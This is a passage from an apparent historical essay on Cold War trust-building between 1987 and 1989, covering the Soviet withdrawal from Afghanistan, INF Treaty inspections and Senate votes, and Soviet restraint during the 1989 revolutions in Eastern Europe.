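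Shultz may also have overestimated how much Moscow was giving up. When he judged the withdrawal, American officials expected it to bring down the Afghan government, and losing an ally would have been a major concession. But Najibullah survived, because Moscow kept paying for his army after it stopped using Soviet soldiers to defend him.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until November 1987, drew no such conclusion. In his 1990 memoirs, he wrote that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that Moscow had given up "its long-term aggressive designs". Weinberger's distrust of Moscow was unusually deep, but he had a serious point. A state may abandon a war because it is losing and still keep the ambitions that led it there. The United States had pulled its troops out of Vietnam in 1973 without giving up its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

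Some people in Washington celebrated the withdrawal as an American success, which supported Weinberger's reading. A National Security Archive account describes the CIA's director, William Webster, and his Afghan team toasting the success of their programme to arm the guerrillas. If American weapons had driven the Soviet army out, the withdrawal was evidence of American strength and only weak evidence of Soviet goodwill.

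### Forced or chosen?

Soviet losses in the war were heavy, but they had been falling for years. According to Pravda figures cited in Mendelson's *Internal Battles and External Wars* (1993), deaths peaked at 2,343 in 1984, then fell to 1,868 in 1985, 1,333 in 1986 and 1,215 in 1987. Meanwhile, American aid to the guerrillas grew from an average of $50 million a year in 1980–84 to $630 million in fiscal year 1987. From September 1986 it included the Stinger, a portable anti-aircraft missile that many people believe won the war.

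The Politburo decided in principle to leave Afghanistan 11 months before the Stinger missiles arrived, so the missiles cannot explain that decision. According to sources that Mendelson cites, Soviet forces had also changed their tactics earlier in 1986, and one guerrilla commander thought people exaggerated the missile's effect. But Gorbachev took more than two years after the decision to announce a withdrawal date, and the missiles and the extra money may well have persuaded hesitant colleagues during that time.

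*Afghanistan and the End of the Cold War* argues that the Soviet Union was not defeated militarily. Soviet forces were still securely established in the country when the accords were signed, and Gorbachev chose to leave a stalemate. He could have kept roughly the same number of troops there for years, and in April 1987 the CIA thought Moscow would probably do so.

Mendelson, who interviewed Soviet officials and advisers in Moscow in 1990 and 1991, argues that learning from failure is not enough to explain why the withdrawal happened when it did. Specialists in Soviet research institutes had developed criticisms of the country's foreign and domestic policies before Gorbachev came to power. Some of them, including Georgy Arbatov, head of the institute for the study of the United States, had advised him since 1983. Arbatov recalled telling Gorbachev that he opposed the war.

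The critics needed a leader who would listen to them and who controlled the Politburo's agenda. In Mendelson's account, Gorbachev gained that control by replacing many senior officials, then gave the specialists more influence. The reluctant silence of October 1985 fits her argument, because Gorbachev was still surrounded by men who had supported the invasion. Halliday also used interviews and declassified Soviet documents in *Soviet foreign policymaking and the Afghanistan war*, and likewise found that Soviet leaders weighed several considerations, not only the battlefield.

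If Mendelson is right, the withdrawal gave outsiders evidence that Moscow's new leadership had different priorities. Earlier leaders had also faced a costly war and had looked for a way out as early as 1983, but they stayed. Gorbachev was more willing to lose an ally for the sake of reform at home and better relations abroad. However, an opportunistic state could also have withdrawn because it decided that Afghanistan was no longer worth the trouble.

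A withdrawal prompted by failure can therefore still be a costly signal, but a weaker one than a withdrawal from a war that is going well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of security-seeking states and 40 per cent of expansionist ones would leave a stalemated war on the terms Gorbachev accepted. A suspicious observer who put the chance that the state was security-seeking at 10 per cent would raise it to 18 per cent after seeing the withdrawal. In the earlier example, where 60 per cent of security-seeking states and 20 per cent of expansionist ones would leave, the estimate rose from 10 per cent to 25. Weinberger evidently thought an expansionist Soviet Union would have been about as likely to leave as a security-seeking one, in which case the withdrawal should hardly change the estimate.

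For some purposes, Western governments did not need to know Gorbachev's motives. Soviet leaders who had concluded from Afghanistan that invasions do not work would be less likely to start another, whether or not they wished the West well. By early 1989 Moscow was also helping to settle wars in Angola and Cambodia. *A Remarkable Realism on Afghanistan*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, took this as a sign that the change extended beyond one failed war.

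Two months after the last soldier left, American intelligence analysts still disagreed about Soviet intentions. In an estimate of April 1989, which the CIA has since released, they agreed that Moscow was very unlikely to give direct military support to another leftist seizure of power in the Third World, as it had in the 1970s. Some analysts considered the withdrawal a historic change in how Soviet leaders defined their national interest. Others thought Gorbachev's policies were largely tactical, and saw a serious risk that Moscow would return to its old behaviour once its economy recovered. They planned to test these views by watching whether Moscow would accept real liberalisation in Eastern Europe and carry out the troop cuts it had announced.

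## 1987 and 1988: what the missile treaty did for trust

Two months before Gorbachev set a date for leaving Afghanistan, he went to Washington and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with Reagan. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and gave both countries three years to destroy the ones they had. Earlier nuclear treaties had only set ceilings, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. The treaty is the best evidence for the view that Soviet actions on arms persuaded the West, because Moscow was scrapping modern missiles and letting American officials watch.

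The Soviet Union gave up about twice as many missiles as the United States. In May 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow* put the numbers at 1,752 Soviet and 867 American missiles. The final totals were about 1,850 and 850.

Both countries also accepted foreign inspectors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*, each could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to designated sites during the first years. American inspectors would live beside the plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, that assembled the SS-20, the main Soviet missile the treaty banned. Soviet inspectors would do the same at a missile plant in Utah.

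### What a cheat would lose

The SS-20 carried three warheads and could hit any capital in Western Europe. A Soviet government that hoped to frighten Western Europe into leaving NATO would have wanted to keep it.

However, the two-to-one ratio exaggerates the Soviet sacrifice. The SS-20 could not reach the United States, whereas the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes. Moscow gave up more missiles but removed a more direct threat to itself, which an expansionist government would also have wanted. As with the abolition plan, removing the missiles would also have made the Soviet lead in tanks and troops more important.

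Accepting inspection is better evidence of Soviet aims because inspection harms a cheating state much more than an honest one. An honest government loses some privacy and runs some risk of being spied on, while one that means to keep forbidden missiles loses the secrecy it needs to hide them. If, to use an invented figure, each short-notice visit had a one in twenty chance of finding a hidden missile, 20 visits would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 60 visits over three years would have a 95 per cent chance.

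Inspectors could visit only designated sites, so a country could cheat by hiding missiles elsewhere. But the treaty also banned production and test flights, so hidden missiles would slowly become less reliable. A cheat could also try to pass off SS-20s as SS-25s, long-range missiles that the treaty allowed, since the two looked alike from outside and came from the same plant. Moscow therefore agreed to open the shelters at SS-25 bases so that American satellites could photograph what was inside.

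In Kydd's theory of reassurance, the INF Treaty counts as the first important costly signal of Soviet aims. Gorbachev's earlier offers had left him free to change his mind. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed missiles that would take years to replace and admitted inspectors to check for cheating.

### Four per cent of the warheads

Alan Cranston, one of the treaty's main supporters in the Senate, said it would eliminate only 4 per cent of the superpowers' nuclear warheads. American intelligence analysts judged that it left the Soviet ability to wage nuclear war intact. Moscow could still destroy every city and base in Western Europe with its long-range missiles.

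The analysts were right about the weapons, but a state can change its aims while keeping its ability to fight. Yarhi-Milo argues that intelligence agencies give priority to data on an adversary's military inventory and then predict its intentions from what they know best. An agency that reasons this way will learn little about intentions from a 4 per cent cut, whatever the reason for it.

Still, the small size of the cut is a problem for Kydd's reading, because an expansionist government would probably have accepted it in the hope of larger gains, such as lower Western defence budgets and an end to SDI. For a government that had always kept its military sites secret, accepting inspection was a much bigger step than accepting the cut.

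The history of the negotiations gave some support to Weinberger's refusal to see the treaty as evidence of new Soviet aims. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe while negotiating to limit the Soviet ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped its own missiles, and Moscow refused. It accepted much the same bargain six years later, after the American missiles had arrived. A hawk could reasonably conclude that Western pressure had worked and that Soviet aims had not changed.

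Pressure does not explain everything Gorbachev conceded. In July 1987 he agreed to give up the missiles in Soviet Asia as well as those in Europe, along with a whole class of shorter-range ones. The American deployment in Western Europe had put much less pressure on him to give up the Asian and shorter-range missiles.

### The Senate debate of 1988

Unlike SALT II, the INF Treaty reached a Senate vote. Senators approved it on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, far more than the two-thirds it needed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves Major Arms Treaty in Time for Opening of Moscow Summit* (1988). Four conservative Republicans (Jesse Helms, Steve Symms, Gordon Humphrey and Malcolm Wallop) and one Democrat, Ernest Hollings, voted against it.

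Senators had many reasons to vote for the treaty, so the final vote is weak evidence of how far they trusted Gorbachev. The amendments they rejected are better evidence. On 20 May, for example, Symms proposed delaying the treaty until Reagan certified that Moscow was obeying the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Senate rejected his amendment 87 to 10, according to Voteview (1988), a database of congressional votes.

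| Proposal | Sponsor | Votes to reject it | Votes on the other side | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the treaty until Reagan certified that Moscow was obeying the ABM Treaty | Symms | 85 | 11 | Voteview |
| Delay it until he certified that Moscow was obeying the bans on chemical and biological warfare | Symms | 86 | 11 | Voteview |
| Delay it until he certified that Moscow was obeying SALT II | Symms | 89 | 8 | Voteview |
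| Delay it until he certified that Soviet figures for the SS-20 were accurate | Helms | 81 | 13 | Voteview |
| Delay it until both countries ratified a treaty cutting long-range weapons | Humphrey | 81 | 5 | Voteview |
| Make any Soviet violation grounds for American withdrawal | Wallop | 66 | 30 | Los Angeles Times |
| Make Reagan certify whether Moscow was meeting its human rights obligations | Larry Pressler | 86 | 10 | Los Angeles Times |

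The condition about the ABM Treaty would probably have blocked the INF Treaty, because Reagan could not honestly have certified Soviet compliance. The illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk was still standing, and his own government had accused Moscow of a violation. Eighty-five senators were therefore willing to go ahead with a new treaty while Moscow was breaking an old one, and confidence in Soviet honesty can hardly have been their reason.

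Pressler's mild amendment was the clearest attempt to tie the treaty to Soviet conduct beyond arms control. He asked Reagan to certify whether the Soviet Union was complying with the Helsinki Final Act, and only ten senators supported him. Pressler had voted against the treaty in committee, but he voted for it on the floor after his amendment failed. The Senate did add a clause to its resolution of approval requiring the president to raise American concerns about human rights with Moscow, but the clause placed no condition on the treaty.

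None of the votes in the table concerned Afghanistan, but senators had raised the war separately. Early in 1988 Reagan answered one senator's speech on it with a letter, now in the Reagan Library, that listed American aims, starting with a prompt and complete Soviet withdrawal. The first Soviet troops left on 15 May, days before the voting began, which made the war harder to use as an argument against the treaty.

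Soviet conduct may still have mattered to the senators who rejected Pressler's amendment. Some may have been satisfied with the prisoners already freed and the emigrants already allowed to leave. Others wanted to avoid embarrassing Reagan, who was about to meet Gorbachev in Moscow. If Soviet troops had invaded another country that spring, the treaty might well have gone unratified, as SALT II did. Better conduct probably helped the treaty by removing a reason to block it, rather than by convincing senators of Soviet good faith.

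The treaty's leading supporters mostly gave other reasons for approving it. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called it "a triumph of solidarity" for NATO and warned that rejecting it could cripple the alliance. Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, praised NATO's steadfastness and said the Senate had closed every loophole it knew of. Cranston wanted a foundation for deeper cuts. Party politics also helped, since 1988 was an election year. According to a recollection in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), Republicans wanted a treaty that would illustrate Reagan's theme of "peace through strength".

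Gorbachev's words about the armies in Europe still met with suspicion. In April 1987 he said in Prague that the side with more forces should reduce them, so that the other side would not have to build up. On 11 May 1988 a senator quoted this with a sarcastic "Hooray" and asked what Moscow had done about it in the year since (Congressional Record, 1988). Gorbachev did not announce large troop cuts until December 1988.

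The closest votes had more to do with distrust of the White House than of Moscow. Reagan's officials had tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow more testing for SDI, and Democrats wanted to stop any president from doing the same to the INF Treaty. The Senate voted 72 to 27 for Byrd's amendment, which bound the White House to the interpretation of the treaty its officials had given senators. A Republican attempt to weaken the amendment failed 53 to 45.

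Senators were also careful about the details of the treaty. Questions from the Armed Services and Intelligence committees delayed the final debate by several days, and Shultz had to return to Geneva to settle them with Shevardnadze. Sam Nunn, the Armed Services chairman, evidently thought exact treaty terms were just as necessary under glasnost.

### Trust, but verify

At the signing, Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) ask whether inspection replaces trust or depends on it. American governments had usually treated inspection as a replacement, asking for inspectors because they assumed that Moscow would cheat if it could.

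At its extreme, this attitude makes inspection useless as a source of trust. Some officials in Reagan's first term believed that a communist government would always cheat, so they saw even a record of compliance as cover for violations not yet found. Allan Krass, a verification specialist, wrote in 1985 that under these assumptions inspection could lead only to demands for more inspection.

Wheeler and his coauthors argue that inspection depends on trust, which they define as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects the other side not to take advantage. On their account, Gorbachev would not have let American inspectors in unless he had come to believe, through his meetings with Reagan, that Reagan would not take advantage of this. He doubted whether Reagan could deliver on his promises, since the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the president, who had less than two years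 left in office. If the talks had failed, Soviet hardliners would have blamed Gorbachev for giving so much away.

Some scholars argue that Gorbachev risked very little, because the Soviet Union had so many other nuclear weapons that no concession on this scale could endanger it. Wheeler and colleagues answer that Soviet leaders themselves disagreed about the danger. In 1986 Gorbachev told Oleg Grinevsky, his negotiator at the Stockholm conference on military activities in Europe, to accept on-site inspections. The General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB objected. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused Grinevsky of treason in front of the Politburo.

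The quarrel is good evidence that the Soviet military saw inspection as a real sacrifice. It did nothing to reassure Western governments at the time, because they could not watch the Politburo argue. They saw only that a government famous for secrecy had agreed to let inspectors in.

The evidence that Gorbachev trusted Reagan before making concessions is weaker. He accepted inspection at Stockholm before the Reykjavik summit, when he was still disappointed by Reagan's answer to his abolition plan. In April 1987, after dropping the SDI condition for a deal on the missiles in Europe, he complained that Washington was practising "very real extortion" and told the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new. Two months later he agreed to inspections of the plants and storage sites for the missiles. A leader who badly wanted a treaty for economic reasons might have done the same without much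 trust in Reagan. Wheeler and his coauthors accept that economic weakness made the concessions easier, but point out that Gorbachev's main rivals for the leadership in 1985 would probably have chosen confrontation under the same pressure.

The Reagan administration seldom matched Gorbachev's concessions, but it did not exploit them. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, later described its approach as not trying to overthrow the Soviet system, continuing to negotiate on arms despite quarrels over human rights or spying, and not boasting when Moscow gave way. Sofaer thought this restraint did much to build Soviet trust in Reagan and Shultz. If so, American conduct outside the missile talks also helped make an arms agreement possible.

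Because of inspection, American ratification required less trust. A senator who thought Gorbachev might be lying could still vote for the treaty, because inspectors would have a good chance of finding out. Wheeler and his coauthors concede that even if the two leaders trusted each other, neither could have won over the sceptics in his own government without strict inspection.

Inspections could also build some trust. Each visit that found what the Soviet government had declared was some evidence of honesty, because a cheating government would have been less likely to pass. But the visits were evidence only about the missiles the treaty covered. While Americans were checking what left the plant at Votkinsk, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme continued elsewhere.

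The right to inspect lasted 13 years, until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew.

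## 1989: Soviet non-intervention in Eastern Europe

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations in New York that the Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whatever NATO did (*Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, 1988). Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and be disbanded. Soviet forces in those three countries would lose 50,000 soldiers, 5,000 tanks and the assault units they would need to cross rivers in an attack.

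Gorbachev also said that "freedom of choice" was a universal principle with no exceptions, and that force could no longer be an instrument of foreign policy. If he meant it, the Soviet Union had abandoned the Brezhnev Doctrine, and Poles or Hungarians could vote out their communist rulers without facing Soviet tanks.

The troop cuts impressed military specialists most. Andrew Goodpaster, a retired general who had commanded NATO's forces, called them the most significant step since the alliance began. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, thought the choice of units mattered more than the numbers, because Moscow was giving up the armoured force it would have needed to attack the West. Blanton quotes both men in *U.S. Policy and the Revolutions of 1989*. He also describes how Douglas MacEachin of the CIA told senators just before the speech that talk of very large cuts was "totally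 unfounded". During the hearing, a news bulletin reported a cut of 500,000 troops.

Gorbachev's promise of free choice was still untested. No ally had yet tried to abandon communism under him, so he gave up nothing by saying that one could. The Soviet Union had accepted much the same principle when it signed the UN Charter in 1945, and had then invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The troop cuts did not prove that Gorbachev would keep his promise either. The history centre RRCHNM, in its introduction to *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*, notes that Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still exceed NATO's. Several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers would remain in Eastern Europe, more than enough to rescue a communist government.

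Gorbachev was also vaguer in private. In March 1989 the Hungarian party leader, Károly Grósz, asked him how far reform could go. According to the secret Hungarian record cited in Blanton's *The End of the Cold War*, Gorbachev ruled out future military interventions but said that change should stay within the limits of "the safekeeping of socialism and assurance of stability". He did not explain what would happen to a country that exceeded those limits.

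### A more sceptical president

Reagan needed little more convincing by then. He had signed the INF Treaty a year before the UN speech, and in Moscow in May 1988 he said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to "another time, another era". He left office on 20 January 1989, before any communist government in Eastern Europe had fallen, so the events of that year cannot explain why he came to trust Gorbachev. They may be why his successor, George H. W. Bush, did.

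George Bush had been Reagan's vice-president for eight years, but his advisers were much warier of Moscow than Reagan and Shultz had become. When Gorbachev tried to discuss arms cuts with Bush in New York, Bush said he could not act until he took office. Gorbachev complained to the Politburo about Bush's indecisiveness. Once in office, Bush ordered a long policy review, and he did not meet Gorbachev again until December 1989.

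Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, thought Gorbachev was potentially more dangerous than earlier Soviet leaders because he wanted to make the Soviet Union a stronger competitor. Scowcroft argued that each of those leaders had eventually done something aggressive that ended the West's wishful thinking. The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989* recalls that Brezhnev had invaded Afghanistan. Gorbachev had not yet done anything comparable, and by Scowcroft's reasoning his good behaviour could count against him as easily as for him. Scowcroft regarded the UN speech as largely rhetoric, and in January he said on television that the Cold War was not over.

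Jack Matlock, whom Bush kept on as ambassador in Moscow, tried to change these views in three cables in February. He argued that Gorbachev was unlikely to order an intervention in Eastern Europe because it would end reform in the Soviet Union. If he was right, the reforms were also evidence about Soviet foreign policy, because Gorbachev would have to sacrifice them to invade a neighbour. But Matlock was predicting what Gorbachev would do in a crisis that had not yet happened.

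Blanton judges that Scowcroft was almost entirely wrong and that American hesitation missed a chance for large arms cuts. The Soviet records he uses support his view that Gorbachev was willing to make deals. But Bush could not read those records, and in early 1989 he had no example of Gorbachev letting an ally go. Some of the hesitation had little to do with trust. Bush and his advisers worried constantly that Gorbachev was more popular in Europe and kept taking the initiative, and Bush wanted to protect himself from the right wing of his party.

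Henry Kissinger, then out of government, proposed a private US-Soviet agreement on Eastern Europe. In Moscow in January 1989, he told Alexander Yakovlev that Bush would work for conditions that allowed political evolution but not an explosion. Chernyaev understood this as an offer of American goodwill in exchange for Eastern Europe. Gorbachev told the Politburo that the idea was worth exploring, as long as it did not leak. In March James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, leaked it, and angry Europeans helped defeat it.

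The failure of Kissinger's plan made later Soviet conduct easier to interpret. If Gorbachev had promised restraint in return for American favours, Western governments could have seen that restraint as part of a bargain, much like the human rights concessions Moscow made in Vienna to get talks on conventional forces.

### Bush's tests

On 11 May 1989 Gorbachev told Baker that he would withdraw 500 nuclear warheads from Eastern Europe. The next day, in a speech at Texas A&M University, Bush said that "promises are never enough" and described the changes he wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Calls for Soviet Openness* (1989) listed these alongside the steps Moscow and its allies had already taken or promised.

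| What Bush asked for | Progress by 12 May 1989 |
|---|---|
| Soviet forces cut to less threatening levels | Gorbachev had promised to cut troop numbers by a tenth and to remove 500 warheads |
| Self-determination for every country in Central and Eastern Europe | Hungarian troops had torn down a section of barbed wire on the Austrian border |
| Practical help in settling regional conflicts | Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, though military supplies continued; Moscow had helped to arrange a Cuban withdrawal from Angola |
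| Lasting political pluralism and respect for human rights in the Soviet Union | The country had held limited but contested elections and tolerated more dissent |

Bush also asked for help against pollution and the drug trade. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Revives Ike's 'Open Skies' Proposal* reports that he also demanded that Moscow allow the distribution of banned newspapers and books and disavow its links with Libya. Apart from force cuts, nearly everything on his list concerned Soviet conduct beyond arms control.

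Bush also proposed letting unarmed aircraft from each alliance fly over the other's territory to take photographs. American officials admitted that their satellites already collected nearly all the same information. Bush wanted to see whether Moscow would agree, and he said Soviet willingness would "reveal their commitment to change". A government with something to hide would find it harder to agree, as with the missile inspections.

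Scowcroft dismissed the offer to withdraw 500 warheads, telling reporters that Gorbachev had designed it mainly to cause trouble within NATO, whose members were arguing about short-range nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that on 24 May Bush welcomed further Soviet proposals for cuts in Europe but said that these alone, "even if implemented", would not remove the Soviet advantage. Besides this military objection, he had doubts about the government making the offers.

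Bush's formal policy, signed in September and excerpted in RRCHNM's *National Security Directive 23* (1989), required Moscow to earn a new relationship rather than simply declare one. Blanton objects that Gorbachev had already met every major condition that spring, while officials were still drafting the directive. That is true of the Soviet elections, but in Eastern Europe Gorbachev had only promised not to interfere, and the Poles had not yet voted.

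### Poland and Hungary

Poland's communist government had suppressed the trade union Solidarity under martial law in 1981, but strikes in 1988 forced it to negotiate. The two sides agreed on an election meant to keep the communists in power by reserving nearly two-thirds of the lower house for them and their allies. The first round took place on 4 June 1989, the same day the Chinese army was shooting demonstrators in Beijing. Solidarity won 160 of the 161 lower-house seats open to it and 92 of the 100 seats in a new Senate, according to RRCHNM's introduction to Bush (1989), *President Bush's Remarks to the Polish National Assembly*. After the second round it held 99 Senate seats.

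Moscow accepted the election result, though it could have pressed the Polish communists to cancel it, threatened to cut off fuel, or used the troops it kept in Poland. In August the communists failed to form a government, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki of Solidarity became the country's first non-communist prime minister since the 1940s. Gorbachev had told the Polish leaders in September 1988 that he supported their negotiations with the opposition, and he did not change his mind when the communists lost.

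Robert Hutchings, who worked on Europe in the White House, later wrote that Mazowiecki's first steps in office convinced him that Europe's division might really be ending. But the Polish government had made Soviet restraint easier. Poland stayed in the Warsaw Pact, the communists kept the defence and interior ministries, and General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who had imposed martial law, became president. A Soviet government that cared mainly about its military position could have accepted this arrangement.

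Bush gave most of the credit to the Poles. In Bush (1989), *A Whole Europe, a Free Europe*, a speech he made in West Germany just before the election, he said that "the forces of freedom" were putting the Soviet status quo on the defensive. After meeting the Solidarity leader, Lech Wałęsa, in Poland in July, he wondered whether the Soviets might still try to stop the changes. On the flight home he wrote to Gorbachev to suggest a meeting, largely because he feared what Moscow might do rather than because he trusted it. He later explained that events were moving dangerously fast and that he did not know how much change Gorbachev would allow.

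Gorbachev had made his promise more specific a few days earlier. In Strasbourg on 6 July he ruled out the use of force by one alliance against another or "within an alliance", which covered invasions like those of Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

Hungary also tested this promise. In June a crowd in Budapest attended the reburial of Imre Nagy, the prime minister executed after the Soviet invasion of 1956, and applauded loudest for a speaker who wanted Soviet troops to leave. In September the Hungarian government fully opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans escaped through it to the West. Moscow could have ordered Hungary to close the border, as East German leaders wished, but let it stay open even though the exodus was weakening East Germany, the Soviet Union's most important ally.

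By early September Bush was more confident. He told the British interviewer David Frost that the Berlin Wall would come down before January 1993 and that he trusted Gorbachev to keep his word. Weeks earlier, his defence secretary, Dick Cheney, had told a veterans' group that the Soviet threat had not diminished, because the Soviet nuclear arsenal was more formidable than before. Cheney was judging the threat by Soviet missiles, which the events in Poland and Hungary had not affected.

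### East Germany and Czechoslovakia

Moscow had more to lose in East Germany than in Poland or Hungary. More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were stationed there, facing NATO, and Soviet tanks had put down an uprising there in 1953. In October 1989 growing crowds marched through Leipzig and other cities. Moscow could have encouraged East German leaders to shoot, or sent its own troops to help. The Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and according to Blanton, Moscow seems to have pressed the East Germans not to use violence, especially in Leipzig.

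On 25 October Gorbachev's spokesman, Gennady Gerasimov, told reporters in Helsinki that the "Frank Sinatra Doctrine" had replaced the Brezhnev Doctrine. The name referred to Sinatra's song "My Way" and meant that each country would now choose its own path. This was another statement that required no immediate action, but it was riskier than the UN speech. Demonstrators who heard it had less reason to be afraid, and if more of them came out, Moscow would need more force to stop them.

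In 1987 one of MacEachin's analysts at the CIA concluded that Moscow would tolerate any government in Eastern Europe that still called itself communist. MacEachin suggested asking what would happen if Eastern Europeans came to believe that Moscow would not use force, but he never followed up. He later admitted that the CIA had neglected the effect of such a belief. In 1989 Eastern Europeans acted on it, and Moscow did not intervene.

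On 9 November an East German official, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly implied at a press conference that travel restrictions were ending at once. Crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall, and border guards without instructions let them through. Gorbachev had not planned this and would have preferred the Wall to stand a while longer, as something to bargain with, so its opening is weak evidence of his aims. But he did not demand that the East Germans close the border again, though he had the Soviet army to back such a demand. Two days later he asked the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, to use his influence to keep events within limits.

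Bush told reporters he was "very pleased", but with so little enthusiasm that they were puzzled. He did not want to humiliate Gorbachev and still worried about how Moscow would react.

In Czechoslovakia, the communist leaders had to judge whether Moscow would help them. Police beat student marchers in Prague on 17 November, and huge protests followed. At a party meeting on 24 November, the prime minister, Ladislav Adamec, argued against using force, partly because the party could no longer count on support from other socialist countries. Georgy Shakhnazarov, an adviser to Gorbachev, recalled that when the Czechoslovak party asked about repressing the demonstrators, Moscow replied that it did not support using force. The communist leadership resigned on the evening of 24 November.

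Even Matlock, who had thought an intervention unlikely, was surprised. He later said that he and his colleagues could not believe Gorbachev would refuse to use force once reform got out of control. Their surprise is a sign that American officials learned a lot from watching Moscow hold back, because they had not already been sure it would.

### Could Moscow have acted differently?

A sceptic might reply that the Soviet Union could no longer afford an invasion. It needed Western credit and lower military spending, and attacking Poland or East Germany would have denied it both. Older Soviet leaders had already decided against one invasion. Politburo records from December 1981 show that Brezhnev's colleagues did not intend to send troops to Poland, even if Solidarity came to power, though they had pressed the Polish communists to crush the movement themselves.

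Comparing 1989 with 1981 helps distinguish a change in Soviet policy from weakness. A government too weak to invade can still urge its allies to use their own police and soldiers, as Moscow did in 1981, but in 1989 Moscow discouraged them from doing so. Western governments could not read the Politburo records at the time, but they could see that no Soviet ally seriously tried to save itself by force until the violence in Romania in December.

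Moscow also gave up far more than in earlier cases. In Afghanistan, Soviet leaders had pulled out their army but kept their client in power with money and weapons. In 1989 they lost control of the countries that separated them from NATO. An opportunistic state might still have decided that holding on was not worth it, but it is hard to see what an expansionist state could have hoped to gain by letting go.

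In a letter to Bush on 28 November, Kohl credited Gorbachev with reform throughout the region. He wrote that Gorbachev had pushed unwilling governments towards openness and accepted changes that sometimes went well beyond those in the Soviet Union. A week earlier Kohl's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, had urged Bush to concentrate on arms control, hoping it would make a Soviet intervention less likely. Bush, however, had wanted to see good Soviet conduct before making arms agreements.

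### Malta

Bush and Gorbachev met at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989. Bush admitted that the speed of change had shocked him. Gorbachev said that when some people accused him of failing his friends in Eastern Europe, he answered that nobody had asked for help and that the changes were constitutional. According to the record that Blanton quotes, Bush replied that it was "thanks to you that they are proceeding peacefully".

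Matlock, who was there, recalls an understanding that the Soviet Union would not intervene to stop political change in Eastern Europe and that the United States would not take advantage of its restraint. Bush repeated this in a letter that Matlock delivered in Moscow. By then most of the communist governments had already given up their monopoly on power, so Gorbachev had shown restraint for months before he received the assurance.

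Bush and Gorbachev still disagreed about Latin America. Bush pressed Gorbachev about Soviet support for Cuba and Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Gorbachev had told him earlier that year that Moscow no longer sent weapons to Nicaragua, but Soviet-made arms kept reaching the country, many through Cuba, which Moscow continued to supply. At Malta, Gorbachev called the idea that the Sandinistas were Marxists "laughable" and said that nobody could give orders to Fidel Castro.

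The arms shipments were an exception to the pattern, and Bush had some reason to bring them up. Even if Moscow could not control Castro, it could have stopped arming him. The subject got more attention than its military importance deserved because the Republican right was especially hostile to Castro and the Sandinistas. A few shiploads of weapons for Central America also mattered little compared with the loss of East Germany.

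Blanton regards personal trust as the Malta summit's only substantial result. That trust did not lead to quick arms agreements. Bush had told Genscher beforehand that the summit would not be an arms control meeting, and afterwards the Pentagon still opposed rapid cuts. The American navy objected to inspections that Moscow was willing to accept. In May 1989 Gorbachev had offered to withdraw all Soviet short-range nuclear weapons from Eastern Europe by 1991, and Baker had called the proposal one-sided. Bush did not pull back American short-range nuclear weapons until the autumn of 1991.

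The revolutions also reduced the Soviet threat whether or not anyone trusted Gorbachev. A Soviet army could hardly attack Western Europe through Poland and Czechoslovakia if those countries' new governments wanted it to leave. Trust alone therefore doesn't explain why Bush was calmer at the end of 1989, since Moscow had shown more peaceful aims and had also lost much of its ability to pursue hostile ones.

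### The American hint about Romania

Romania was the only country in the Soviet alliance where the revolution led to armed fighting. Its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had opposed the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia and kept his distance from Moscow, while running one of the most repressive governments in Europe. Protests began in Timișoara in mid-December 1989, and his forces fired on the crowds. He accused Moscow of organising the unrest and preparing an attack. *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Moscow* (Bucur, 1989) relayed the answer that the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Ivan Aboimov, gave on 22 December. Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day. A new National Salvation Front claimed power, but fighting continued.

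On 24 December Matlock went to see Aboimov. According to Aboimov (1989), who wrote *Record of Conversation with US Ambassador to the USSR, J. Matlock* the next day, Matlock asked what Moscow would do if the Front appealed for military help. He then hinted that Washington might not regard Soviet military involvement as an example of the Brezhnev Doctrine. Aboimov replied that his government could not imagine such a step "even theoretically". He added that the Americans could keep the Brezhnev Doctrine as a gift, an apparent reference to Panama, which Bush had invaded four days earlier to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega.

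Matlock confirmed the main points in a 2024 essay, though he remembered some details differently. His written instructions were only to ask for the Soviet view of events. A senior State Department official then phoned and told him to say that Bush would not see Soviet use of force in Romania, for instance to rescue Soviet citizens, as a breach of the Malta understanding. The official warned him not to sound encouraging, and Matlock answered that he did not see how he could avoid it.

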